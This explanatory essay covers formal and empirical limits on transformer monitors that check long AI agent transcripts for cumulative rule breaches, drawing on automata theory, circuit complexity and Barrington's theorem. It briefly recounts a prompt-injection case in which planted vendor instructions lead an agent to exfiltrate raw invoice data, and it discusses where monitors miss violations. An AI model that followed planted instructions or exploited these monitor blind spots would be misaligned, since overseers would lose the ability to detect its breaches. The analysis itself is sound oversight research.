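# Formal limits on what transformer monitors can verify about long agent transcripts

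## How a transformer reads an agent's transcript, and what a formal limit is

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools. It runs commands, sends email or moves money, and reads each result before choosing its next step. Its transcript is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A monitor is a system that reads a transcript, during or after the run, and reports whether the agent broke a stated rule. The monitor is usually a language model too, and most language models are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017.

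Some breaches are plain from a single step, but others can be found only by counting events, adding up amounts, or tracking a changing setting through the whole record. Many proofs and some experiments bear on whether a transformer can reliably find breaches of the second kind in a long record, but it takes care to work out which question each result applies to.

### Local and cumulative violations

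*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, planted instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the sending tool, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file is a breach because of where its contents came from, which the request does not show. This is a cumulative violation, meaning one that can be recognized only by relating an action to earlier events. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from a single action and its arguments.

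A military case in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) has the same structure. An agent that plans casualty evacuations requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plots a route across the forward line, adds a mention of ammunition to the cargo manifest's free-text narrative, and crosses the line. Each of the four calls is admissible on its own. To refuse the last one, a monitor must read the narrative, keep a record of the marking, and track the aircraft's position.

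Such rules are common in ordinary commerce. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the examples of a shop that must not ship before it has confirmed payment and a finance agent that must not exceed an account's daily limit. It also distinguishes runtime monitoring, which follows the agent as it works, from offline auditing of stored logs. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) deals with offline cases where the policy arrives only after the run is over and the transcript is in storage.

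A monitor can miss a real breach, which is a missed detection, or report one that never happened, which is a false alarm. It can easily avoid either error by making more of the other. If it flags everything, for example, it misses no breaches but raises a false alarm on every legitimate action. Hossain and colleagues saw both errors in people. They had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, approve or deny agents' requests, half of which were violations. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones. Those who also saw the exact arguments, the user's original instruction and a full chronological log approved 32.5% and 87.5%. The groups were small, but even with this evidence on the screen and workflows of at most 12 steps, people approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

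### One session, five rules

Consider a much longer case. An agent handles customer accounts in a single session of 600,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and 4,000 tool calls, or about 150 tokens for each call. Logging is on at the start. The operator has set five rules:

- Rule A: never delete the production database.
- Rule B: issue at most 50 refunds, and refund at most $10,000 to any one customer.
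- Rule C: send external email only while the latest approval status is "granted".
- Rule D: never write to production while logging is off. One and the same command switches logging on and off.
- Rule E: pay only the account that holds the "verified" label. The agent can swap labels between five accounts.

Rule A is local, meaning that a deletion command breaks it wherever the command appears in the transcript. A monitor could therefore check each of the 4,000 calls separately, without remembering the others.

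Checking any of the other four rules, the cumulative ones, requires information from earlier steps that the offending call does not contain. The fifty-first refund looks just like the fifth. Whether an email is allowed depends on an approval notice that may be 2,000 calls back, and on whether a later notice revoked it. Under rule D, the same command turns logging on and off, so the state at a given write depends on whether the agent has issued that command an odd or even number of times. Under rule E, a swap between accounts 2 and 5 moves the verified label only if one of them holds it at that moment, which depends on all the earlier swaps. The four rules are not equally hard to check.

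### From text to verdict

A transformer first converts each token in the transcript into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers that it looks up in a table. It also incorporates the token's position, so the same word can be represented differently at step 12 and step 3,900.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention is the part that moves information from one place in the text to another. In the standard form that Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, set out, the model computes three new vectors from the vector at each position $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

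$$
s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad
\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad
a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j
$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The middle formula, the softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one, so attention is always a weighted average. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The restriction to $j \le i$, called the causal mask, means that a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. A layer computes several such averages in parallel, and each one is called a head. In principle, attention can reach any earlier token regardless of distance, so a head processing a payment in step 3,900 can put most of its weight on an event in step 12.

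The other part of the layer is a feedforward network, a small calculation that the model applies to each position separately. It can combine facts that attention has already brought together at one position, but it can't bring in information from other positions. The layer adds the results of both parts to its input vector and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, the model computes its output from the vector at the final position. For a monitor, this output could be a probability that the agent broke the rule, with an alarm raised at one half or above. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

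A model has a fixed number of layers and a fixed context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Strobl and colleagues mention a window of 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, and a monitor for the session above would need one almost five times as large. Fitting the transcript into the window guarantees only that the model receives it.

### A reader who keeps a running note

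A clerk with a notepad would go about the job differently. For rule D the note is one word, "on" or "off", and the clerk changes it at each switch command. For the first half of rule B it is a number. Hossain and colleagues built the monitor in their own system on this plan and wrote it as

$$
S_t = F(S_{t-1}, e_t)
$$

where $e_t$ is the latest event, $S_{t-1}$ is the note as it stood before, and $F$ is the rule for updating it. Their note records resources, recipients, permissions and the ancestry of each file. By the end of the long session such a reader has made 4,000 updates, each of which started from the result of the one before.

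A transformer has no such chain in a single forward pass. Each layer works on all positions at once, and the vector for an event in layer 10 depends only on what layer 9 produced for that event and earlier ones. The first layer therefore can't use the last layer's result for event 500 when it processes event 501. The longest sequence of steps that build on one another is about as long as the stack of layers, whether the transcript holds 40 calls or 4,000. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a forward pass can compute only what a shallow circuit can. A shallow circuit is a network of simple logic gates whose number of stages does not grow with the input.

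A transformer with fixed depth can still do some cumulative checks. It can compute a sum, for example, because each of its few layers does many computations in parallel and the terms can be added in any order. Tracking a series of swaps is harder because their order matters. If the model writes text before its verdict, it gains more sequential steps because it can read what it has already written.

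### What a formal limit establishes

In proofs about monitors, theorists treat a rule as a set of sequences, here all the transcripts that break it. A transformer recognizes the set if it answers "yes" to every transcript in it and "no" to all others, with no missed detections or false alarms at any length. A typical negative result is that no setting of the weights lets a certain kind of transformer recognize the set.

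Every such transformer therefore gets at least one transcript wrong. The theorem need not give the length of that transcript or how common such errors are. It would still hold for a monitor that is right on every session anyone will ever run and first fails on a transcript of ten million events.

Strobl and colleagues defend proving results about unbounded length even though every real context window is finite. They argue that a cap on length makes every set finite, and many distinctions between easy and hard problems then disappear, because a big enough lookup table can handle any finite list of cases. They add that practical windows keep growing, and that some theoretical obstacles seem to appear even at short lengths. In one experiment they cite, transformers failed to learn to tell an odd number of 1s from an even number on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. This is the parity problem, and rule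 D is a version of it.

A formal limit also depends on the kind of transformer it describes. Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer cannot recognize parity if each head attends to only one position. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that does recognize it, using softmax attention instead. Limits also depend on precision, the number of bits the model uses for each internal number. If precision is fixed and a head spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text, its attention weights all round to zero. Many theorists therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, although it is fixed in real models. For 600,000 tokens, this means some small multiple of 20 bits.

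Other limits rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Rule E has the form of a well-known problem about permutations of five items, and Strobl and colleagues conclude only that a transformer *probably* cannot recognize it in one pass. The proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC0 and NC1, are different, which most researchers believe. Such beliefs are sometimes wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that researchers had derived many other hardness results from that hypothesis. The refutation does not affect whether TC0 and NC1 differ, but it is a good reason to state the assumption along with the limit.

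A proof of the missing assumption may be some time away. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow ranks it as the year's most important complexity result so far, but writes that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

### Three senses of "cannot"

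A claim that a transformer cannot check a rule may be about representation, meaning that no choice of weights would let the model check the rule, regardless of how long it trains or how good the data is. The conditional result for rule E is a claim of this kind, and it covers a single forward pass.

A weaker claim is that the model does not learn the check. Suitable weights exist, but training fails to find them, or finds a shortcut that works only at the lengths in the training data. Parity looks like such a case. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the predictions of seven theories with the behavior of small trained transformers and of large language models. On parity, the small models could not fit even their training examples. Several of the theories had predicted failure because transformers lack the expressive power, but the pattern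 suggests an obstacle in training. Across the seven theories, predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, as one would expect if "easy" often means that a theorist built a solution by hand.

The third claim is that a particular model does not do the check reliably, whatever the reason. Only measurement can settle it. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models judge rules about the order of events less accurately as the events move further apart, and as the number of rules and facts to track increases. Length alone has a less regular effect. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, with the decisive request at the midpoint. Two models lost up to 39 percentage points as the transcripts grew, while the other five held steady or improved, and scores on short sessions did not predict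 which models would get worse. Even the longest transcripts tested were far shorter than one with 4,000 calls.

A measured failure is not necessarily the result of a formal limit. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) tested a task closely related to rule E. Each document listed the starting rooms of five people, followed by up to 1,000 lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms", and the models had to say where everyone ended up. At 1,000 lines, with written reasoning allowed, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents, while five of the other seven models solved one or none.

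Lee cautions that the theoretical bound concerns inputs of arbitrary length and does not establish the cause of errors on finite ones. In his shorter tests, a model with 27 billion parameters answered only 3 of 100 two-event sequences correctly without visible reasoning, usually repeating the latest event as its answer. A theorem about unbounded length cannot explain errors on sequences that short. When the same model wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. Reading the individual swaps was not the difficulty in the long documents either. Lee gave seven of the models the 1,000-line documents in 50-line pieces and asked only for a list of the swaps. All seven listed every swap correctly, including four that had solved none of the documents on their own.

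## What each kind of rule requires any monitor to remember

Some limits apply to every monitor, whether it is a transformer, a short program or a person taking notes, because they come from the rule being checked.

### Rules that no procedure can check

For some rules, no monitor can be exact, meaning that it has no missed detections and no false alarms. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers rules under which nothing the agent does later can undo a breach. The monitor in the paper sees each action just before it happens and can stop the program.

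They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given sequence is in the set. One direction follows easily because an exact monitor is itself such an algorithm. We can test a sequence by feeding it to the monitor action by action and checking whether the monitor flags a violation.

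Rules about actions that the monitor can observe are usually decidable. If the operator lists the harmful actions, the monitor only has to compare each action with the list. Rules A to E are all decidable. A rule about what a piece of text would do can be undecidable. Suppose the operator forbids the agent to hand over any script that would delete the production database when run. No algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary script whether it will ever perform a given action, so this rule has no exact monitor. A monitor that lets no such script through must also block infinitely many harmless sequences.

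The operator can get round this in two ways. One is to have the monitor also watch the script as it runs and stop the deletion, which turns the problem back into rule A. The other is to accept only scripts guaranteed to finish within a number of steps computable from their text. The monitor can then run each script in isolation and see what it does.

The theorem doesn't imply that monitors for undecidable rules must fail often. Real transcripts have a maximum length, so a big enough lookup table would be an exact monitor. For an undecidable rule, however, no single algorithm can construct the correct table for every length limit. There is also no minimum error rate. For the related problem of filtering text outputs, Amer and colleagues show that for any probability distribution over outputs, some filter blocks everything forbidden and blocks permitted outputs with arbitrarily low probability.

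The timing of the monitor's decision can also matter. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must allow or block each action before it takes effect. Such a gate cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It has to decide on the payment before the confirmation could occur, and blocking the payment would penalize an agent that was about to confirm it. An auditor with the finished log can check the rule by remembering only whether a payment still awaits confirmation.

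### How much a monitor must carry forward

A monitor that judges each request separately retains nothing from earlier requests. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes a system that scores agents' requests for risk and admits or refuses them, and compares a version without memory to one that adds signals from earlier requests. Both used the same scoring function and thresholds. The version without memory approved all 500 requests, while the version with memory issued its first refusal at request 11. The experiment's design almost guaranteed this result, because the abuse was visible only across multiple requests. But many real policies also require information beyond the current request. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) lists policies that depend on refund history, cumulative spending, order status and checks for duplicate payments, and names two agent tools,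 AGT and Omnigent, with built-in cost budgets.

To see how much memory a rule requires, consider a monitor that reads the transcript once, from start to end, and keeps only a note. If two different histories leave it with the same note, it will give the same verdicts on whatever comes next. The notes must therefore differ whenever some continuation would be a breach after one history but not after the other. If a rule divides histories into $k$ situations that differ in this way, the monitor needs at least $k$ different notes, which take

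$$
\log_2 k \text{ bits.}
$$

*PHOENIX* (2021), which is about monitoring a phone's exchanges with the cellular network, uses the same formula, in which a monitor with $N$ states needs $\log_2 N$ bits to store its current state.

Before any breach of rule D, the monitor only has to remember whether logging is on or off, which takes one bit. If it must also remember that a breach has already happened, there are three situations to distinguish. That takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, which rounds up to two.

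To check rule B's cap of 50 refunds, a monitor needs a separate note for each count from 0 to 50 and one for "already breached". Sessions with 20 and 21 refunds may look equally harmless, but 30 more refunds would bring the first to exactly 50 and put the second over the cap. Distinguishing 52 notes takes six bits. Five bits allow only 32, so at least two counts would share a note, and the monitor would misjudge some session. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (2021) describes a common compromise for monitors with too few states. They count correctly up to some value and underestimate anything larger, which for a refund cap means missing breaches.

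The other half of rule B, at most $10,000 per customer, takes more memory. In whole dollars, one customer's permitted total can take 10,001 values, which is about 13.3 bits. A shop with 1,000 customers and no cap on the number of refunds would need about 13,300 bits. The cap of 50 refunds reduces this, because at most 50 customers can then have a total above zero, but the monitor must still remember which customers they are. After a refund of $10,000 to one customer, another dollar breaks the limit only if it goes to the same customer. If there is no limit on the number of possible customers, there is no limit on the number of situations the monitor must tell apart, so no note of fixed size is enough.

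*Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011) draws the general conclusion that monitors for rules with parameters, such as a customer's name, must be allowed infinitely many states, even though any one finite session reaches only finitely many of them. Ray's model of a monitor accordingly has a separate counter for each key. For a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, the key is a recipient $k$ together with a day $w$, and the monitor allows a transfer of $v$ dollars only if

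$$
\text{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c,
$$

where $c$ is the cap. This check is simple, but analyzing policies with counters can be much harder than applying them. Ray shows that an algorithm can determine whether a policy is nontrivial if its counters only go up and it compares each of them with fixed limits. With two counters that can also go down and that the policy can test for zero, no algorithm can do so in general.

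Apart from the customer totals, the monitor of the 600,000-token session needs to remember very little. Before any breach there are 51 possible refund counts, two approval statuses, two logging settings and five places where the "verified" label can be, so the 51 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 1,020 combinations fit into ten bits. A transformer keeps the whole transcript in its context, so this bound matters more for monitors that pass a short summary from one part of a transcript to the next. For a transformer, the difficulty of rules C, D and E depends on how events change the note, and hardly at all on the note's size.

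### Rules as finite automata

The standard model of a reader with a fixed-size note is the finite automaton. In the notation of *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), it consists of a finite set of events $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$ and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for each current state and event. For a whole sequence one applies the function repeatedly:

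$$
\delta(q, w\sigma) = \delta(\delta(q, w), \sigma),
$$

where $w$ is the sequence so far and $\sigma$ the latest event. A monitor also needs a starting state and a list of the states that count as a breach. In 1957 John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a finite automaton can recognize a rule exactly when the number of distinguishable situations is finite, and that the smallest such automaton has one state for each.

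The automaton for rule D has the states "on", "off" and "breached", and starts in "on". The switch command moves it between "on" and "off". A write to production changes nothing in "on" but moves the automaton from "off" to "breached", which it never leaves. All other events leave the state unchanged. A write to production is therefore a breach after one switch command but legitimate after two, because the second returns the automaton to "on".

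Rule C also takes three states: "granted", "not granted" and "breached". A status notice that says "granted" leads to the state "granted" from either of the first two states, so the monitor no longer needs to remember which one it was in. *Effective Theories for Circuits and Automata* (DeDeo, 2011) calls such an event a reset. The switch command in rule D is instead a permutation. It exchanges the two states, so the current setting still depends on every switch command since the start.

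An automaton reads events, but a transcript is text, so a person or program must first convert the text into events. Ray's theorem on enforceable rules therefore assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice, only a fallible judge can answer such questions.

### Basic units and four levels

In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a few kinds of basic unit are enough to build any finite automaton. The units form a cascade, in which each unit reads the incoming event and the states of the units before it, but not those of the units after it (Zimmermann, 2020, *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*). In DeDeo's example, two toggles count modulo 4. The first flips at every event, and the second flips only when the first is in one particular state, so together they run through four combinations before returning to the start.

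One kind of unit is the flip-flop, a two-state memory that an event can set to either value or leave alone. The others come from groups, collections of reversible rearrangements such as rotations or reorderings. A group is simple if it cannot be split into smaller ones, much as a prime number cannot be split into smaller factors. The easiest simple groups to picture are cycles of prime length, the shortest of which is the toggle. DeDeo points out that everything irreversible in an automaton reduces to flip-flops, whereas the reversible part can contain many different units that do not reduce to one another.

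*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses the decomposition to sort state-tracking problems into four levels, each of which includes the ones before it:

- **r-trivial:** a program gives a variable a value once and never changes it. The only units are one-way latches, which an event can set but not clear.
- **Aperiodic:** later values can overwrite earlier ones, as when a program sets x to 4 and later to 2. The units are flip-flops.
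- **Soluble:** the new value can depend on the old one, as in x = x + 5 modulo some fixed number. Cycles of prime length join the flip-flops.
- **General finite:** variables can exchange values. Any simple group may appear.

At the first two levels, repeating the same event or block of events eventually stops changing the state, whereas repeated switch commands keep changing the state of a toggle. Formally, a rule is aperiodic if for every element $x$ there is a number $n$ with $x^n = x^{n+1}$. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events with operators such as "always" and "until", can express exactly the aperiodic rules. LTL can therefore express rule C but not rule D, because it cannot distinguish an even number of switch commands from an odd one.

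Rule A is a single latch, which the first deletion sets. Rule C is on the aperiodic level and rule D on the soluble one. The cap of 50 refunds is r-trivial because the count stops at the breach and never returns to an earlier value, although a program would count refunds with x = x + 1, which looks like a soluble update. The rule could be built as a row of 51 latches, where each refund sets the first unset latch and the last latch signals a breach. A cap of 5,000 refunds would be on the same level but would take 5,002 states. A count that can also fall, such as the number of items an agent has on hold, is aperiodic if it stops at a floor and a ceiling.

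Such a rule can be awkward to write even though it is formally easy. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that the temporal logic common in runtime monitoring cannot add numbers. A rule that limits the rate of false alarms over a rolling window, for example, must either encode each possible count as a separate state or be written in a richer language that supports arithmetic.

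Running totals for a fixed list of customers would also be r-trivial. With an open-ended list, the totals are not finite-state, so they fall outside the hierarchy. The paper on the hierarchy lists unboundedly many variables as an open extension that would bring in many practical tasks. Every state count in the table includes "already breached" as a state.

| Rule | What the monitor keeps | States | Whole bits | Level |
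|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A: no deletion | whether one has occurred | 2 | 1 | r-trivial |
| B: at most 50 refunds | the count | 52 | 6 | r-trivial |
| B: at most $10,000, one customer | the total in whole dollars | 10,002 | 14 | r-trivial |
| B: the same, any number of customers | a total for each | no limit | no limit | not finite-state |
| C: email only while "granted" | the latest status | 3 | 2 | aperiodic |
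| D: no writes while logging is off | the current setting | 3 | 2 | soluble |
| E: pay only the verified account | where the label is | 6 | 3 | general finite |

A rule's level is different from the number of states it needs. The refund cap needs almost nine times as many states as rule E but is three levels below it. The highest level a transformer can reach depends on assumptions about its attention and precision, and the four levels were chosen partly because they match results about this.

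### Why five accounts

Rule E is the hardest of the five even though the monitor only has to track which account holds one label. Suppose account 1 holds it. If the agent swaps accounts 1 and 2, then accounts 2 and 3, the label ends up at account 3, but reversing the order of the swaps puts it at account 2. Such swaps can produce all 120 orderings of five labels, which form the permutation group $S_5$.

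What matters is whether the job can be split into easier stages. Order-dependence alone is not enough, since order already matters with three accounts. The job can be split with four accounts because there are only three ways to divide them into two pairs: 1 and 2 against 3 and 4, 1 and 3 against 2 and 4, or 1 and 4 against 2 and 3. Each swap either leaves a division unchanged or turns it into another of the three. A first machine can therefore track the three divisions without knowing anything else about the labels, and further machines can fill in the rest. All of these machines break down into cycles of length two and three, so the four-account version of rule E is soluble, like rule D.

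With five accounts, the only coarser fact a monitor can track separately is whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. That leaves 60 orderings, which form the alternating group $A_5$, the smallest non-cyclic simple group. Because $A_5$ is simple, the tracking can't be divided into further stages. The hierarchy's shorthand, which puts swaps on the top level, is therefore strictly correct only for five or more items.

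### When every event matters

Another way to compare rules is by sensitivity, the number of places in a sequence where changing a single event would change the answer. Suppose a log contains 1,000 events, and each may or may not be the command that switches logging on or off. Changing any one event reverses the final state of logging, so the sensitivity is 1,000. If the events are instead approval notices under rule C, only the last one affects the final status, so the sensitivity is 1.

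Averaged over random sequences of $n$ events, sensitivity grows more slowly than $n$ for aperiodic problems and in proportion to $n$ for all others. Individual transcripts can differ from this average. Even rule A, the simplest, is highly sensitive on a session of 4,000 calls with no deletion, because turning any one call into a deletion would change the verdict.

A little arithmetic shows what sensitivity means for a monitor that sometimes misreads an event. Suppose it misreads each event independently with probability $\varepsilon$, taking a switch command for something else or the reverse. Its final state is correct if the number of mistakes is even, which has probability

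$$
\frac{1 + (1 - 2\varepsilon)^n}{2}.
$$

If the monitor makes one mistake per 1,000 events on average, it has the right setting 91% of the time after 100 events and 57% after 1,000, not much better than a coin toss. Under rule C, a monitor that misreads one status notice in 1,000 is right about the current status 99.9% of the time however long the session lasts, because each notice states the status afresh and earlier mistakes don't carry over.

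*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also measures the sensitivity of concrete problems, defined as the share of steps in a program at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. In its test problems, the median sensitivity is 0.08 on the two lower levels, 0.76 for soluble problems and 0.75 for general finite ones. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes toggles from overwritten values but not from swaps among five accounts.

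For comparison, the researchers applied the same measure to CruxEval, a benchmark of short Python functions with given inputs and expected outputs. They followed the path each function takes on its input and unrolled any loops. The results peaked at very low and very high sensitivity, with a smoother spread between. They conclude that understanding ordinary code often requires periodic state tracking, the kind found on the soluble and general finite levels.

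That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The link between high sensitivity and periodic rules concerns how sensitivity grows with length, while each CruxEval function is a single short program. A function that builds a string piece by piece can also depend on every step without toggling or swapping anything. The researchers leave open where periodic problems arise in natural data more broadly. The agent policies in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* suggest that agent rules have a different mix from code, with mostly budgets and quotas that accumulate and statuses that later events overwrite, often with a separate record for each user or order.

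## What a transformer can compute in one pass over the transcript

Checking Rule C, D or E requires a note with only a few possible values, but a transformer has to relate thousands of events to one another in a fixed number of layers. Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to find out what so few layers can compute.

### Circuits and three classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same stage can work in parallel, so depth measures how long the circuit takes, much as the number of layers does in a transformer.

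Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs. Checking a rule on transcripts of every length therefore takes a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. In the classes that matter here, the size may grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The classes differ in their depth and their gates, as Strobl and colleagues set out:

- **AC0:** the depth is the same for every $n$, and AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
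- **TC0:** the same, with the addition of majority gates, which output 1 if at least half of their inputs are 1.
- **NC1:** each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of $n$.

Rule A is in AC0, since one OR gate can combine the answers for all 4,000 calls. Parity is outside AC0 but inside TC0, along with sorting, multiplication and division. A majority gate with some inputs fixed at 0 or 1 can test whether at least $k$ of the others are 1. A circuit can therefore test in parallel, for every $k$, whether the agent has issued exactly $k$ switch commands, and feed the results for odd $k$ into one OR gate. For 4,000 events this takes thousands of gates but only about four stages.

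NC1 contains every rule that a finite automaton can check. Each event corresponds to a small table that gives the next state for each current state. Each round combines neighboring tables in pairs, and each combined table describes the events of both. After 12 rounds, a single table covers 4,000 events, and doubling the number of events adds one round.

Every problem in AC0 is in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is in NC1. TC0 is larger than AC0 because it contains parity, which is not in AC0. Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0.

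### Why one pass is a shallow circuit

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, softmax attention and logarithmic precision can compute in one pass only what TC0 circuits can compute. The proof replaces each part of the model with a circuit of constant depth.

Most parts can be lookup tables. With logarithmic precision, the vector at one position takes up some fixed multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits, say $c \log_2 n$, so it has at most

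$$
2^{c \log_2 n} = n^c
$$

possible values. A circuit can compute any function of the vector with one AND gate for each possible value and an OR gate over those for which the answer is 1. For a real model, whose vectors have thousands of entries, $c$ is in the thousands and nobody could build the table. The theorem needs only a fixed power of $n$.

Attention also has to add up contributions from all $n$ positions, which are too many inputs for a table of this kind. Instead, the circuit writes the numbers in binary and uses majority gates to count the ones in every column at once. For a long transcript, this replaces 600,000 numbers with a few dozen column counts, which another constant-depth circuit can add.

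A whole layer then goes as follows:

1. Tables compute the query, key and value at every position.
2. For every pair of positions, a table computes the score and its exponential.
3. Addition circuits sum the exponentials, and tables divide by the sum to get the weights.
4. Tables multiply the weights by the values, and addition circuits sum the products.
5. Tables carry out the feedforward network and the remaining steps at each position.

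Each step in a layer has constant depth, so the layer does too. Extra heads run in parallel, so they make the circuit larger but not deeper. If a layer has depth $k$, a model with $L$ layers has depth $kL$, and neither $k$ nor $L$ depends on the length of the transcript.

The result is stronger because a transformer uses the same weights at every input length. A circuit family can use an unrelated circuit for each length, and without further restrictions such families can recognize even some undecidable sets. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer's circuits are more regular. According to Strobl and colleagues, a procedure can answer questions about their individual gates and wires in time proportional to $\log n$. Circuit families this regular cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, which is a sum with one term for each way of choosing one entry from every row and column. That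 limit needs no unproved assumption, but an agent policy is unlikely to require computing a permanent, and the limit on rule E does need one.

### Barrington's theorem and rule E

The word problem for $S_5$ is to compute the overall result of carrying out a sequence of rearrangements of five items in order. In 1989 David Barrington proved that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and that a very simple circuit can translate any other problem in NC1 into it.

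The translation turns the value of each gate into a sequence of rearrangements. If the value is 0, the sequence cancels out and leaves everything in place. If the value is 1, it amounts to a five-cycle, which moves all five items around a ring. Suppose that the sequences $P$ and $Q$ encode the inputs of an AND gate, with five-cycles $\sigma$ and $\tau$. The sequence for the gate's output is

$$
P \; Q \; P^{-1} \; Q^{-1},
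$$

where $P^{-1}$ undoes $P$. If the first input is 0, then $P$ and $P^{-1}$ have no effect and $Q^{-1}$ undoes $Q$, so the whole sequence cancels. The same happens if the second input is 0. If both are 1, the sequence amounts to $\sigma\tau\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}$. With five items, one can choose $\sigma$ and $\tau$ so that this is another five-cycle, ready for use at the next gate. A NOT gate takes one extra rearrangement, and AND and NOT together can replace OR. Each stage makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of depth $2\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of roughly $n^4$ rearrangements, which is still a fixed power of $n$.

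The construction fails for four items because the group of their rearrangements is soluble. Repeatedly taking combinations of the form $\sigma\tau\sigma^{-1}\tau^{-1}$ therefore gives smaller and smaller subgroups, until only the rearrangement that leaves everything in place remains. According to *Ceiling of a Task*, the theorem holds for every group that is not soluble, which includes the group of rearrangements of five or more items.

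Rule E has this form. Four swaps or fewer can produce any rearrangement of five labels, so an agent could write out Barrington's sequence as swap commands. Suppose the verified label starts at account 1 and the session ends with a payment to account 1. The payment is legitimate if the swaps cancel out, but it is a breach if they amount to a five-cycle, because the label has then moved. A monitor that classifies every such transcript correctly can therefore evaluate any circuit in NC1.

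If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can decide rule E at every length in one pass. If one could, Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits would decide rule E in TC0. Applying Barrington's translation to the input of those circuits would then place all of NC1 in TC0.

A transformer may also be unable to perform checks other than Rule E in one pass. Strobl and colleagues list evaluating Boolean formulas as another NC1-complete problem. A monitor would face this problem if the policy arrived as text with exceptions nested to any depth. They also list deciding whether two points in a network are connected, which a transformer cannot do in one pass under a similar assumption. Checking whether confidential rows reached a file through a chain of copies is a closely related problem when the number of files is unlimited.

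### Whether the two classes differ

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have proved that TC0 and NC1 are different. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, a November paper, treats this as an assumption.

Recent results on related questions don't settle whether TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof that VP and VNP differ is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, and Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity that these could be much weaker than Boolean circuits. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication also contains a new lower bound for Boolean circuits that decide whether all the items in a list are different. The bound grows as $n$ times a power of $\log n$, while earlier bounds for such problems were only linear. Separating TC0 from NC1 would require showing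 that some problem in NC1 needs constant-depth circuits whose size grows faster than every power of $n$. The list problem can't be that problem, because a constant-depth circuit can solve it by comparing all pairs.

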